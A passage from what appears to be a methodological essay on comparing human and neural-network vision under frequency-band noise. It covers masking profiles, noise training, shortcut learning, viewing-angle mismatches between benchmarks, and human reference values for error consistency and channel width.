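A model's own profile is more useful for predicting when it will fail than its distance from the human profile. An engineer whose camera produces coarse interference, for example, needs to know whether the model tolerates it. The human profile helps predict which failures will surprise people. Someone checking pictures with coarse noise would have no reason to expect an older network to get them wrong. The human profile is a poor guide to adversarial attacks, because steering networks towards it did not make them more robust.

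Training can also change how a model responds to noise. Jang, McCormack and Tong (2021), in *Noise-trained deep neural networks effectively predict human vision and its neural responses*, found that standard networks were unusually sensitive to white noise and less impaired by noise in which neighbouring pixels have similar values, a pattern qualitatively different from the human one. After training on noisy pictures, the networks resembled people more and predicted how much noise people could tolerate in individual images, which is a stricter test than matching an average curve. These results also mean that a developer could improve a masking score simply by adding noise to the training pictures, so the score would need to come with a description of the training.

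The human profile is of little use for finding shortcuts. A frequency shortcut is specific to a class, such as container ships or window screens, whereas the masking curve averages over 16 categories. The experiment had about 31 pictures for each combination of frequency and noise strength, or roughly two per category, which is far too few to measure a separate profile for each class. An unusual profile also doesn't show that a cue is misleading.

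### What a sound test would fix

*Five points to check when comparing visual perception in humans and machines* advises researchers to match the conditions for humans and machines as closely as possible and to state any remaining differences. For a frequency benchmark, viewing angle is the most important condition. Brain-Score, for example, treats a model's input as 8 degrees wide, so it surrounds the 3-degree pictures of the model-vs-human benchmark with grey. If the input is 224 pixels wide, the picture shrinks to 84 pixels and can hold at most 42 cycles, which cuts off part of the human channel. Wolff and colleagues report that error-consistency scores from Brain-Score and model-vs-human don't match.

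Experiments should therefore show people the pictures at a measured distance and in at least two sizes. If the channel stays at the same number of cycles per image, it depends mainly on the objects. If it stays at the same number of cycles per degree, it depends mainly on the eye, and the model needs a filter that matches the viewing conditions before its profile can be compared with the human one.

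Researchers also need to choose exposure duration and contrast carefully. A test could show people images for 200 milliseconds and for one longer duration, using the same contrast for people and models. An ordinary classifier has no exposure time, so it would have only one profile, and researchers could check which of the two human profiles it resembles more.

The same people should name the same pictures with noise added to one band, with that band removed, and with only that band left. This would show directly whether the conflict between the blur and channel results comes from the method. The noise should be strong enough to lower human accuracy in every band, and its strength should rise in steps smaller than a doubling. Otherwise an observer's general tolerance of noise will keep distorting the measured width. *A Turing Test for artificial nets devoted to vision* already offers a set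 of detection stimuli online.

Finally, the score needs a human reference. For error consistency, that is the average agreement of 0.43 between people rather than the theoretical maximum of 0.674, because a model above 0.43 would already predict people's errors better than another person does. For channel width, each participant could be treated as the model and compared with the rest. In the existing individual fits, one standard deviation either side of the average runs from about 0.9 to 2.0 octaves. By this preliminary measure, the Noisy Student EfficientNet, at 2.3, is only slightly outside the usual human range, while ViT-B, at 3.5, is well beyond it.
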